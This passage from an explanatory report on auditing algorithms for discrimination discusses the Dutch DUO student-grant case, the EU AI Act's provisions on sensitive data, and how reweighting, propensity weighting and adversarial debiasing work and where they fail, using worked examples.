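Surveying even a small sample of applicants would give the auditor an estimate of $d$, but the people who answer may not be typical. If all of the invented lender's approved applicants answered a survey and only half of the refused ones did, the approval rates would appear to be 75% for A and 46% for B. The impact ratio would rise from 0.5 to 0.62 although no decision had changed. Asking at the time of application avoids this problem, but some applicants may suspect that their answers will affect the decision.

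A statistics agency may already hold the missing protected attribute. The auditor or the institution sends the decisions to the agency, which links them to its own records and returns only totals for each group. Amsterdam also disclosed only aggregate figures when it tested its welfare model. These arrangements protect individuals' privacy, but the auditor has to know in advance which totals to request.

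Running the auditor's code where the data are held allows more flexible analysis. The auditor writes and tests a program on made-up records, the custodian runs it on the real ones, and only approved results leave the secure system. The custodian must still check for combinations of results that identify someone. If one table covers 30 people and another covers the same people except one, subtracting the second from the first reveals that person's group. The auditor must trust that the custodian supplied complete data and ran the program unchanged, which is a bigger concern when the custodian is the institution being audited.

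### The Dutch student-grant audit

From 2012 to 2023 the Dutch student-finance agency, DUO, used an algorithm to look for students who claimed the grant for living away from home while still living with their parents. It was a simple points system that gave higher scores to vocational students, younger students and those registered close to their parents' address. Staff then went through the resulting lists and chose whom to investigate, often with a home visit.

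Journalists reported in June 2023 that DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, accused students from ethnic minorities of fraud noticeably more often than others, but the agency had no data on students' origins. The evidence was indirect, based on surnames and assessments, until Statistics Netherlands shared its data the following year, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). The education ministry hired the consultancy PwC to investigate, and PwC used migration statistics by postcode. It concluded that DUO had indirectly discriminated, as Dutch News' *Student finance group Duo did discriminate in fraud probes* (2024) reported, and the government apologized the same day, March 1, 2024.

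Direct measurements followed in May 2024 in *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen*, by Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation that DUO had brought in. Statistics Netherlands linked more than 300,000 grant recipients to their own and their parents' countries of birth and returned totals for 1,401 groups of students. It rounded the totals to the nearest ten and withheld groups of fewer than ten people.

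In 2014, 22% of the 248,650 recipients had a non-European migration background, meaning that they or a parent were born outside Europe. Compared with students of Dutch origin, they were:

- 2.0 times as likely to get a high-risk label from the algorithm;
- 6.2 times as likely to be selected by staff for a check;
- 3.0 times as likely to receive a home visit that found no misuse.

The algorithm was only part of the problem, because even among students it had labelled high-risk, staff were 5.5 times as likely to select those with a non-European background. Algorithm Audit found no sign of prejudice by individual officials, and suggested that work instructions could have caused some of the gap. For example, staff were told not to visit student housing, and they considered whether a student was registered with relatives.

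Two of the algorithm's inputs, level of education and distance from the parents' home, acted as proxies for a non-European background. Students with this background made up 63% of those in the lowest levels of vocational education but only 13% of those at university, and they more often lived near their parents. Age only partly offset the effect of these two inputs. These students tended to be older, and the algorithm gave older students lower scores.

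A single ratio can mislead. In 2019, students with a non-European background were only 0.9 times as likely as Dutch-origin students to get a high-risk label. Many were migrants whose parents' address was unknown, and the algorithm put such students in a separate "unknown" category. But Dutch-born children of non-European migrants were still overrepresented in the high-risk categories, and staff were still 3.6 times as likely to select students with a non-European background for a check.

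Algorithm Audit could not break the 2019 risk categories down by type of education, because the totals did not include that combination. Rounding also makes percentages for small groups imprecise, since a reported 10 out of 20 could be 10 out of 24 (42%) or 14 out of 15 (93%). Algorithm Audit also could not establish whether students with a non-European background misused the grant more often. They made up 86% of those DUO caught in 2014, but DUO had checked them far more often, and a separate random sample was too small to give an answer.

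The government later announced €61 million in compensation. In November 2024 the Dutch data protection authority found that DUO had violated the GDPR, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*. In June 2026 a state commission cited the case when it recommended that public services stop using data-driven profiling, according to Cursor's *State Commission*.

### Searching without any group data

Holstege and colleagues audited the same algorithm again to see what they could have found without data from Statistics Netherlands. Their tool starts with all students in one cluster. It repeatedly picks the cluster in which the risk labels vary most and splits it into groups of students with similar characteristics, until the clusters reach a minimum size. They set aside 20% of the data to test whether the clusters really differed, because a search through many possible splits will find some differences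 by chance.

For 2014, the tool found three clusters, in which the algorithm had labelled 3%, 19% and 50% of students high-risk. The researchers used the national statistics to estimate that students with a non-European background made up 10%, 17% and 41% of these clusters. The cluster with the most high-risk labels consisted largely of vocational students who lived near their parents.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because any algorithm that sorts people by risk will produce clusters with different shares of high-risk labels, whether or not it disadvantages a protected group. The tool clustered students on the same three characteristics the algorithm had used to score them, so the clusters largely reproduced the scoring rules. The researchers still needed the national statistics to show a link with migration background, and they present the tool only as a starting point for human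 experts. The clusters also depend on the tool's settings. In an earlier run by Algorithm Audit, the highest-risk cluster contained only students at the upper levels of vocational education and left out the lowest levels, where the share with a non-European background was highest.

Complaints are another possible source of information. *Interventional Fairness with Indirect Knowledge of Unobserved Protected Attributes* (2021) describes a method for finding inputs that are correlated in the whole population but not among people whose decisions were flagged as unfair. If everyone in the flagged group shares the same protected attribute, the attribute can't produce a correlation within that group, so a correlation that disappears there suggests that both inputs are proxies for the attribute. The method depends on the complaints coming from one group. This would have been roughly true in the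 student-grant case, where 85% of the students who formally objected in 2014 had a non-European background.

### What the EU's AI Act allows

The AI Act originally allowed providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning the organizations that develop them or have them developed, to process special categories of data to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on July 27, 2026, deleted that provision, Article 10(5), and replaced it with a broader Article 4a. The new article also covers organizations that use high-risk systems, as well as providers and users of other AI systems and models. They may process the data only if this is strictly necessary to address biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They must also:

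- show that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough;
- limit reuse of the data and protect it with measures such as pseudonymization;
- control and document who has access;
- keep the data from other parties;
- delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
- record why they needed it.

The article already applies, although the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027, so providers can start checking for bias before they have to comply. For the newly covered organizations and systems, the article permits checks for bias but doesn't require them.

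Two EU data-protection bodies, the EDPB and EDPS, had supported the extension in principle. For systems that aren't high-risk, they wanted it to apply only where bias could have sufficiently serious effects. They also recommended keeping the strict-necessity standard, and the final text keeps it.

The conditions may still make outside audits difficult. The ban on access by other parties appears to stop a company from handing the data to an independent auditor, so running the auditor's code on the company's system may be the better option. If a statistics agency can provide adequate totals, a company may also struggle to show that it needs individual records. And because the company must delete the data after correcting a bias, it may have to collect the data again to check whether the correction lasted. The article may not help at all with an algorithm like DUO's, since a points system written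 by hand may not count as AI under the Act.

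## Reweighting: how it works and what it reveals

If an auditor has the training data and knows each person's group, another test becomes possible: retrain the model on records in which group and outcome are unrelated, and see what changes. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, proposed a simple way to produce such records, which they called reweighing. It leaves every record as it is but makes the training algorithm count some records more heavily than others. A record's weight depends only on the person's group $g$ and recorded outcome $y$:

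$$w(g,y) = \frac{P(g)\,P(y)}{P(g,y)}$$

The numerator is the share of records that would combine this group with this outcome if the two were unrelated. The denominator is the actual share. For the invented lender, the weights are:

| | Records | Share if unrelated | Actual share | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, approved | 300 | 22.5% | 30% | 0.75 | 225 |
| A, refused | 200 | 27.5% | 20% | 1.375 | 275 |
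| B, approved | 150 | 22.5% | 15% | 1.5 | 225 |
| B, refused | 350 | 27.5% | 35% | 0.786 | 275 |

Each group now has 225 approvals out of 500, or 45%, which is also the original rate for all applicants. During training, the loss for each applicant is multiplied by that applicant's weight, so a mistake about an approved member of B adds twice as much to the total loss as the same mistake about an approved member of A.

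The weights also equalize approval rates across the districts, although the formula doesn't include district. In the North, the 60 approved members of A count as 45 and the 120 approved members of B count as 180, for 225 out of 500. The South also comes to 225. A blind model trained on the weighted records therefore scores everyone 0.45, which removes the South's 18-point advantage but leaves the lender unable to rank applicants.

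The lender needs to know applicants' groups only during training. Kamiran and Calders wanted this because they thought it contradictory for a model to use the protected attribute to avoid depending on it. *BiMi Sheets* (2025) notes that reweighting works with any type of model that can take the weights into account during training. Amsterdam used it on its welfare model.

Kamiran and Calders say that a model trained on reweighted data is likely to discriminate less, but they don't promise that its predictions will be equal. A small change to the lender's records shows why they were right to be cautious.

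### When the input matters within each group

Suppose the officers had approved more applicants in the South from both groups, perhaps because homes there were better collateral:

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 44 of 100 (44%) | 104 of 400 (26%) | 148 of 500 (29.6%) |
| South | 256 of 400 (64%) | 46 of 100 (46%) | 302 of 500 (60.4%) |
| Total | 300 of 500 (60%) | 150 of 500 (30%) | 450 of 1,000 (45%) |

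Each group's total is the same as before, so the weights are too. The next table compares the blind model with and without the weights, and adds Pope and Sydnor's method of averaging the attribute out. The last column gives the impact ratio when the lender approves everyone who scores above 0.45.

| Model | North score | South score | Mean for A | Mean for B | Ratio of means | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
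| Blind | 0.296 | 0.604 | 0.542 | 0.358 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| Averaged | 0.350 | 0.550 | 0.510 | 0.390 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Reweighted | 0.379 | 0.521 | 0.492 | 0.407 | 0.83 | 0.25 |

Reweighting changes none of the lender's decisions. The lender still approves everyone in the South and refuses everyone in the North, even though the ratio of mean scores rises from 0.66 to 0.83, which looks like a pass under the four-fifths rule.

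The weights make group independent of outcome, but group is still correlated with the inputs. About four-fifths of group A still lives in the South, and living there still predicts approval within both groups. The model therefore still scores the South higher, and the cut-off still falls between the two scores, so the decisions don't change. Moving the cut-off past either score would make the lender approve everyone or no one. A real model has more inputs and many more distinct scores, so reweighting would change some decisions. But a developer who reports only mean scores may be describing an improvement that changes few decisions.

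Reweighting also removes too much of the South's advantage. Within each group, the officers' decisions favored people in the South by 20 points. The blind model increases this advantage to 30.8 points, and the additional 10.8 are the proxy effect. Averaging removes exactly those 10.8 points, but reweighting reduces the advantage to 14.1, which is 5.9 points below the officers' own within-group difference.

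This happens because the 30-point gap between the groups has two sources. Twelve points arise because more of group A's members live in the South, and the other 18 are the gap between A and B within each district. The weights remove all 30 points, including the 12 due to district, so in the weighted records group B is ahead within each district, by 40% to 30% in the North and 62% to 49% in the South.

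Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, call this reverse discrimination. In their example, a university admits 19% of women and 41% of men. Most of the women apply to medicine, which is harder to get into, and this explains 12 points of the 22-point gap. The university's preference for men within each programme accounts for the other 10. A method that closes the whole gap has to favour women within programmes. The researchers found this overshoot in two census datasets when they relabelled or resampled the records. Both methods have the same goal as reweighting.

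Calculating the weights separately within each district would not remove the proxy effect for the invented lender. The formula preserves the overall approval rate of whatever set of records it is applied to, so the blind model would still score the North 0.296 and the South 0.604. Žliobaitė and colleagues avoid this problem by aiming for the simple average of the two groups' rates in each district, which here would be 35% in the North and 55% in the South. Their method needs someone to decide which inputs may explain a gap, and they leave that decision to the law or to experts in the field.

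### Retraining as a test

To use reweighting as a test, an auditor works through three steps:

1. Train the model twice on the same records with the same settings, once without weights and once with them.
2. Subtract each person's first score from their second.
3. Look at who gained, who lost, and whose decision changed.

The difference is the part of a person's score that came from the link between group and outcome in the training data. In the changed records, every Northern applicant gains 0.083 and every Southern applicant loses 0.083. The four-fifths of group B who live in the North gain, as do the 100 members of group A who live there, while the 100 members of B in the South lose. Because the scores change by district and not by group, the auditor can tell that the model picked up the link through district.

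The pattern is harder to see with dozens of inputs. *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues, 2025) compares how a model uses its inputs before and after a correction. It uses Shapley values, which divide each prediction into contributions from the inputs, and extends them to pairs of inputs that act together. The loan applicants are simulated, so the researchers know exactly how much prejudice went into the approvals.

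Many training algorithms make random choices, so scores can shift between two runs even without reweighting. The auditor should first retrain the unweighted model a few times to measure how large these shifts are.

An auditor can also over-interpret the result. Treating the whole change as a proxy effect would put that effect at 16.7 points in the changed records (30.8 minus 14.1), but the true figure is 10.8. The other 5.9 points are the legitimate effect of district, which the weights removed by mistake. In *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022) propose a stricter standard, that a correction should remove the influence of the protected attribute and preserve the influence of every other input. They measured these influences and found that leading fairness methods could turn other inputs into proxies or discriminate in reverse.

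The test can also miss a proxy altogether. If a lender's bonus for first-time borrowers cancels out its penalty on a minority district, the groups have equal approval rates, so every weight is 1 and retraining changes nothing.

Estimating group membership causes a milder version of the same problem. If the auditor estimated group from district alone, the weight for approved members of B would be 1.14 instead of 1.5, so the test would understate the link.

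The comparison also cannot show whether the recorded outcomes were fair. The weights come from four counts, and those counts are the same whether the officers refused members of B out of prejudice or because fewer of them could repay.

Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, tested reweighting on data in which the outcomes are correct. They simulated a medical condition 3,000 times, with 10,000 patients each time, and trained models on the same data with and without weights. Group was one of the inputs, and the other inputs were unrelated to it, so there were no proxies. In one set of simulations, group A made up 20% of patients and had the condition more often than group B (13.5% against 10%).

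The weights roughly halved the gap in positive predictions, from 4.1 to 2.1 percentage points, and narrowed the gap in missed cases. But about three-quarters of the narrowing in missed cases came from missing more cases in group A, where the share missed rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more patients for every 10,000 members of the group. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed these changes. One type of model, a decision tree, had almost no gap in missed cases before reweighting, and the weights created one of 4.3 points.

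A formula explains who pays. In a logistic regression that has group among its inputs, the weights shift the log-odds of every prediction for group $g$ by

$$\operatorname{logit}P(Y=1) - \operatorname{logit}P(Y=1\mid g)$$

where $\operatorname{logit}p$ is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. This pulls each group towards the overall rate. A large group largely determines that rate and barely moves, while a small group has much further to go. The shift for the group with more cases was −0.26 when it was the minority and −0.07 when it was the majority.

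The formula also accounts for the remaining gap. Rates of 13.5% and 10% differ by 0.34 in log-odds, so the weights reduce the gap between the two groups by 0.34. Ionescu and colleagues had set the difference between otherwise identical patients at 0.70, so about half of it remained.

Their discussion of postpartum depression shows that the effect of reweighting depends on how cases are recorded. If a minority really has a higher rate of depression and doctors record every case, the weights cause the model to miss more of its patients. If doctors screen the minority less often, its recorded rate may be too low, and the weights raise its predicted risk and correct part of the error. An auditor has to find out how the outcomes were recorded before deciding which case applies.

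### Propensity weighting and the choice of characteristics

Auditors also use weights without retraining anything, to compare people from different groups who have similar legitimate characteristics. Qureshi, Kamiran and colleagues (2016), in *Causal Discrimination Discovery Through Propensity Score Analysis*, start from the propensity score $e(x)$, which is the probability that someone with characteristics $x$ belongs to the protected group. Everyone outside that group gets the weight

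$$w(x) = \frac{e(x)}{1-e(x)}$$

Reweighting counts people in the comparison group more heavily if they resemble the protected group, until the two groups have the same mix of characteristics. Any remaining gap in decisions isn't due to differences in those characteristics.

Suppose B is the protected group and district is the only characteristic. In the North, $e$ is 0.8, so each member of A there counts as 4 people. In the South, each counts as a quarter of a person. The 100 Northern members of A now carry the weight of 400 people and the 400 Southern members that of 100, just like group B. The table shows A's approval rate minus B's, in percentage points:

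| Decisions | No weighting | Weighted by district |
|---|---|---|
| Officers, original records | 30 | 30 |
| Officers, changed records | 30 | 18 |
| Blind model with cut-off | 60 | 0 |

The officers' results make sense. District explained none of the gap in the original records and 12 points of it in the changed ones. But the blind model gets a perfect result despite having the worst disparity of all. It decides only by district, so once the auditor accepts district as a legitimate characteristic, no disparity remains unexplained.

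Redlining would pass for the same reason, as Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018) point out in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*. They call this included-variable bias. They also give the example of *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court case that established disparate impact, in which a company required a high school diploma for promotion although it had little to do with the work. Comparing only Black and white employees with the same education would have hidden the effect of the diploma requirement. Leaving out a relevant characteristic causes the opposite problem, omitted-variable bias. If lenders consider payment history and the auditor has no record of it, a difference in payment history will look like discrimination.

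Auditors can't weight by every characteristic they have, so they still have to choose. Qureshi and colleagues selected characteristics that correlated with both group and outcome, left the final decision to an expert, and dropped any nearly equivalent to group. In the Adult census data, they kept marital status, age, occupation and working hours, but dropped a person's relationship to the householder as a proxy for sex. There was also a practical reason to drop it, since only three of the 2,331 people recorded as wives were men, and weighting by relationship alone would have made each of those men count as 776 people. Žliobaitė and colleagues found that relationship would explain much of the income gap between the sexes if the law allowed it as an explanation.

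The weights can reverse a finding. Qureshi and colleagues imagine a woman with an unfavourable outcome and the 15 people most similar to her. Four of the seven women among them also had an unfavourable outcome, compared with three of the eight men, a gap of 20 percentage points against women. If the five men with favourable outcomes have characteristics much more typical of women, with a propensity score of 0.8, the gap grows to 44 points. If those five men resemble no women, their weight is zero and the gap becomes 43 points in women's favour.

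Jung and colleagues suggest a way to limit the auditor's discretion. They use all the available information, including the protected attribute, to estimate each person's risk of the outcome the decision-maker cares about. They then compare people with the same estimated risk, so a characteristic such as district counts only as far as it predicts that outcome. Using records of 2.2 million police stops in New York, they estimated each person's likelihood of carrying a weapon. Officers searched Black and Hispanic people more often than white people with the same estimated likelihood, and the disparity was considerably larger than in a standard analysis that adjusted for every characteristic separately.

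This method works only if the decision has a measurable goal and the records of it are sound. The invented lender's records contain approvals but not repayments, so an auditor couldn't use it there. Because no set of records is complete, Jung and colleagues also calculate how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to overturn the result.

Propensity scores have other uses in audits. *Whence Is A Model Fair?* (2025) uses them to divide test data into people who have a close counterpart in the other group and people who don't, then checks how the measured disparity depends on the proportion of each. *KAISEN* (2026) uses propensity weights when recalibrating clinical risk models for each group. Matching the groups doesn't always remove a disparity. In *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets* (2020), weighting made Black and white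 offenders' characteristics overlap almost perfectly but didn't materially change the disparity in the algorithm's errors.

### Variants

For training algorithms that can't use weights, Kamiran and Calders suggest resampling, which duplicates some records and drops others until each combination of group and outcome has its weighted count. The lender would then have 225 approved members of B instead of 150. The records can be chosen at random or with a preference for borderline cases, where prejudice is most likely to have changed the outcome. Kamiran and Calders also tried relabelling borderline cases. For the invented lender, this would change 75 of B's refusals to approvals and 75 of A's approvals to refusals, so 15% of the records would no longer match the officers' decisions.

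Group-balanced sampling draws equal numbers from each group. It helps when the training data include too few members of a minority, but it would not help the invented lender, which already has 500 records from each group. *FairBalance* (2021) instead balances the outcomes within each group, so that approvals and refusals carry equal weight in both A and B. It is designed to achieve equalized odds, not equal selection rates.

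Other methods adjust the weights as they go. For models that learn from a stream of cases, Inácio and colleagues replace the fixed counts in Kamiran and Calders' formula with running averages that favour recent data, and limit how large or small a weight can be. *Causal Fairness-Guided Dataset Reweighting using Neural Networks* (2023) trains a network to find weights that satisfy a causal definition of fairness while keeping the data close to the original.

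Iterative methods use the model's predictions as well as the records. Inácio and colleagues tested one such method, exponentiated gradient reduction, which trains a model, checks how far it violates a chosen fairness measure, adjusts, and trains again. It produces a set of models and picks one at random for each decision. This approach would detect the impact ratio of 0.25 that the fixed weights left in place. With district as the only input, however, it could equalize the two groups' approval rates only by approving the same share of each district, which amounts to a lottery.

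Worst-group training, also known as group distributionally robust optimization, repeatedly increases the weight of whichever group the model currently predicts worst. It minimizes the largest of the groups' average errors:

$$\min_\theta\,\max_g\; E[\text{error}_\theta \mid g]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's settings. This method protects a small group from a model that performs well only on the majority. It doesn't aim for equal selection rates, and it measures errors against the recorded outcomes, even if those outcomes are unfair.

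## Adversarial debiasing: how it works and where it fails

Basic reweighting changes the training data but doesn't check what the model learns from them. Adversarial debiasing adds a check during training. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) describes a well-known version in which a second model, the adversary, tries to infer each person's group from the output of the main model, the predictor. The two models train at the same time, so the adversary gets better at inferring the group while the predictor learns to estimate the outcome without revealing the group.

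The invented lender's blind model scores the South 0.54 and the North 0.36. An adversary that guesses group A for the higher score and group B for the lower one is correct for 80% of applicants. The predictor's only input is district, so it can defeat this adversary only by giving both districts the same score. The same is true for the changed records, in which district predicted approval within each group. Reweighting left the South 14.1 points ahead on those records, whereas fully successful adversarial debiasing would leave no difference.

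A predictor that receives group membership as an input can also hide the group from the adversary by penalizing one group directly. Zhang and colleagues simulated people in two groups, 0 and 1, with a useful measurement that averaged one point higher in group 1. An ordinary model gave the measurement and the group a weight of 0.7 each. With an adversary, the model gave the measurement a weight of 0.6 and the group a weight of −0.6, which cancelled the effect of group 1's higher average. The score no longer revealed the group, but only because the model explicitly lowered the score of everyone in group 1. A lender that did this could face a claim of disparate treatment.

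### The update rule

Both models learn in small steps. A loss measures how wrong a model's answers are, and the gradient of the loss shows how fast it would rise if each weight in the model increased slightly. Subtracting a small multiple of the gradient from the weights therefore reduces the loss. The adversary learns in this ordinary way. For the predictor's weights, let $g_P$ be the gradient of the predictor's own loss and $g_A$ the gradient of the adversary's loss. The predictor subtracts a small multiple of

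$$g_P - \frac{g_P\cdot g_A}{g_A\cdot g_A}\,g_A - \alpha\,g_A$$

where the dot means multiplying two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results.

- $g_P$ is the ordinary step towards better predictions.
- The middle term, called the projection, is the part of that step that lies along the adversary's gradient. Subtracting it leaves a step that doesn't affect the adversary's loss.
- $\alpha\,g_A$ pushes the weights in the direction that makes the adversary's guesses worse, and $\alpha$ sets how hard.

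Suppose the invented lender adds applicants' incomes, and income is unrelated to group. At some point in training, $g_P$ is −4 for the weight on district and −2 for the weight on income, so raising either would improve the predictions. The adversary's gradient, $g_A$, is −1 for district and 0 for income, so only a higher weight on district would help the adversary. With $\alpha$ set to 1, the weights would change in these proportions:

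| Terms used | Change in district's weight | Change in income's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +4 | +2 |
| Prediction and $\alpha$ term | +3 | +2 |
| Prediction and projection | 0 | +2 |
| All three | −1 | +2 |

With the $\alpha$ term alone, the weight on district still rises here, because the benefit to prediction outweighs the penalty. The projection prevents this, but it never makes the adversary's task harder. With the projection alone, Zhang and colleagues therefore expect the predictor to drift towards helping the adversary, since each step uses a random sample of the data.

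Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) proved that if both models converge under certain conditions, the adversary gains nothing from seeing the predictor's output. One condition is that the adversary's loss is convex in its own weights and concave in the predictor's, which they acknowledge is usually not true of neural networks. The proof guarantees that the output is independent of group only if the adversary also predicts group as well as any adversary could.

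Adversarial debiasing can also fail to converge. Zhang and colleagues call the method "hard to get right and often touchy" because poor settings make training diverge quickly. They had to increase $\alpha$ steadily during training while reducing the step size. Results can also vary widely between runs. In *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025), the method's gap in selection rates on the Adult data was 16.3 percentage points, plus or minus 7.5.

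### Showing the adversary the true outcome

An adversary that receives only the predictor's output pushes the predictor towards demographic parity, because any difference between the groups' scores helps the adversary predict the protected attribute. Zhang and colleagues also give the adversary the true outcome, which changes the target to equalized odds.

The invented lender's model described earlier had a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups. It selected 280 members of A and 190 members of B. An adversary that sees only these decisions can guess A for everyone selected and B for everyone else. It will be right about 590 of the 1,000 applicants, which is better than chance, so training pushes the predictor to change.

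If the adversary also sees the officers' decisions, it can guess A for the 450 people they approved and B for the 550 they refused, and be right about 650 applicants without using the model's decisions. Adding the model's decisions doesn't improve its guesses. Among applicants the officers approved, A outnumbers B by two to one whether the model selected them (240 to 120) or not (60 to 30). Among those they refused, the ratio of A to B is four to seven in both cases. The adversary therefore puts no pressure on the predictor to change, although the selection rates are still 56% for A and 38% for B. The benchmark for this adversary is 65% accuracy, not 50%, because the officers' decisions alone give some information about group.

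Zhang and colleagues tested this version on the Adult data, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000:

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False negative rate | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

The remaining differences between women and men are not statistically significant, and overall accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 84.5%. But the false negative rates converged almost entirely because the model got worse for men. It correctly identified only two more of the 590 high-earning women in the test data and missed 222 more of the 3,256 high-earning men.

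### Gradient reversal

Other methods attach the adversary to the model's internal representation, which is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a person's inputs and then uses to calculate its prediction. If the representation contains no information about group, the prediction can't either.

The usual technique comes from *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), which aimed to make models trained on one kind of data work on another. It inserts a gradient reversal layer between the representation and the adversary. The layer passes the representation forward unchanged, but multiplies the gradient coming back from the adversary by $-\lambda$. The part of the network that produces the representation therefore learns from

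$$g_P - \lambda\,g_A$$

This is Zhang and colleagues' rule without the projection. In the example above, the weight on district begins to fall only when $\lambda$ exceeds 4. *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and Storkey, 2015) was an early paper on using an adversary to make representations fairer.

A representation without group information would be useful for more than one model. *10 Years of Fair Representations* (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2024) describes a trusted regulator that uses people's protected attributes to produce such representations and gives companies only the representations. The companies could then train any models they liked, but the arrangement works only if the group information is gone.

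### An adversary at chance proves little

Developers can watch the adversary's accuracy during training, but a fall to chance is not a good enough reason to stop, as Elazar and Goldberg (2018) showed in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained networks on tweets to predict either the sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user. They balanced the data so that neither task had any link to the author's race, gender or age, and a random guess at any of these would be right half the time. They used gradient reversal to try to remove the attribute. After training, they froze the network and trained a probe, a new classifier that tries to predict the attribute from the network's representation.

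| Task | Attribute | Probe's accuracy without an adversary | Probe's accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

In the sentiment experiment, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, which looked like complete success. But the probe, which had the same design and learned from the same tweets, reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on new tweets. Race was unusually easy to detect in this dataset because the race labels came from an earlier model that relied partly on the words in the tweets. However, gender and age also leaked.

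Stronger adversaries didn't reliably remove information about race. Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, higher values of $\lambda$ and several adversaries at once. Five adversaries cut the probe's accuracy on race to 54.8%, but with ten the network couldn't learn the sentiment task at all. When they made race correlate with sentiment, as protected attributes often do with outcomes in real data, most of the stronger settings leaked more information about race than the standard one.

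Studies from 2026 report the same problem in newer systems. Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, trained a network to predict the age of mice from gene activity while hiding attributes of the samples. A simple probe still recovered considerable information about those attributes. The probe's accuracy tended to fall as they strengthened the adversary, but not consistently.

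Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, applied gradient reversal to a language model that summarizes hospital stays. The adversary targeted the representation at the end of the prompt, and probes could then barely predict the patient's recorded race from it. But race remained much easier to recover from the average of the representations across the whole prompt, which the adversary had not targeted. Search and analysis systems often store this kind of average.

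The result of an audit can also depend on the type of probe. *FairSplit* (2026) splits a representation into one part meant to contain the protected attribute and a second part meant to be free of it. On image features, a linear probe's balanced accuracy on the second part was only 50% to 64%, but a nonlinear probe recovered the attribute in every setting. An auditor who used only the linear probe could have passed some of these representations.

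### Why traces survive

One likely reason is that the representation keeps changing while the adversary trains. Suppose a representation marks the South with +1 and the North with −1, and then swaps the signs. An adversary that still uses the old rule will be wrong about most people, even though the representation identifies everyone's district perfectly. A probe trained afterwards avoids this problem because the representation is by then fixed.

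There is also a mathematical reason. Cerrato and colleagues proved that if no layer of a network ever gives two different inputs the same output, every layer contains exactly as much information about the protected attribute as the inputs do. Training might move the values for North and South from 0 and 1 to 0.4500 and 0.4501. An adversary may be unable to use such a small difference, but a probe that rescales the numbers can. The theorem covers networks with common smooth activation functions and unlimited numerical precision. It may not hold for networks that add randomness or heavily round their internal numbers.

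Their experiments fit the theorem. They tested eight methods on six datasets, using software that automatically searches for the best probe. Methods that relied on randomness or rounding came close to hiding the attribute when debiasing was strong. Gradient reversal and the other methods that used neither randomness nor rounding often left probes able to predict the attribute well above chance.

Some of these models made reasonably similar decisions across groups even though their representations still revealed group membership. Cerrato and colleagues suggest that the part of the model that turns the representation into a prediction may be weak. When group and outcome are correlated, a model that predicts the outcome badly will also treat the groups more alike. Similar decisions across groups therefore don't show that the representation is free of information about group membership.

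### What complete removal would mean

*Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers shouldn't want to remove all information about the protected attribute if base rates differ between groups. If a representation $Z$ has the same distribution in every group, then so does any score or decision calculated from it. Complete removal therefore implies demographic parity and inherits parity's conflicts with equalized odds and calibration.

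It also sets a minimum on errors. Let $e_A$ and $e_B$ be the shares of each group that the model gets wrong, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ the base rates. A group's error rate is at least the difference between its selection rate and its base rate. If 60% of a group has the outcome and the model selects 45%, it must miss at least 15%. When both groups have the same selection rate $s$,

$$e_A + e_B \ge |p_A - s| + |p_B - s| \ge |p_A - p_B|$$

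For the invented lender, the error rates for groups A and B must add up to at least 0.3. If the lender approves 45% of each group, it will be wrong about at least 15% of A and 15% of B. If it approves 60% of each, it could make no errors for A but would be wrong about at least 30% of B. The result doesn't determine which group should bear the errors.

"Error" here means a departure from the recorded outcome. If the loan officers refused members of B out of prejudice, some of these departures would correct their decisions. The argument against complete removal is therefore strongest when the recorded outcomes are reliable, as with a confirmed diagnosis, and weakest when they are past human decisions.

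Parikh and colleagues also consider a weaker goal, which they call class-conditional invariance. The representation may reveal a person's group, but only as far as the outcome itself does:

$$P(Z \mid Y, A) = P(Z \mid Y)$$

Here $Y$ is the outcome and $A$ the group. This implies equalized odds for the same reason that complete removal implies parity. If a group's base rate changes over time but the people with and without the outcome otherwise stay the same, equalized odds still holds and parity generally doesn't. In one test, widening the difference in base rates raised the parity gap of models with complete removal from 0.02 to 0.19, while the equalized-odds gap of class-conditional models stayed small.

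The weaker goal still conflicts with calibration and can hide medically important differences. If sick patients in one group tend to be more severely ill than those in the other, the model has to represent both sets of sick patients alike, so the same representation corresponds to different severity in each group.

### Experiments on X-rays and tabular data

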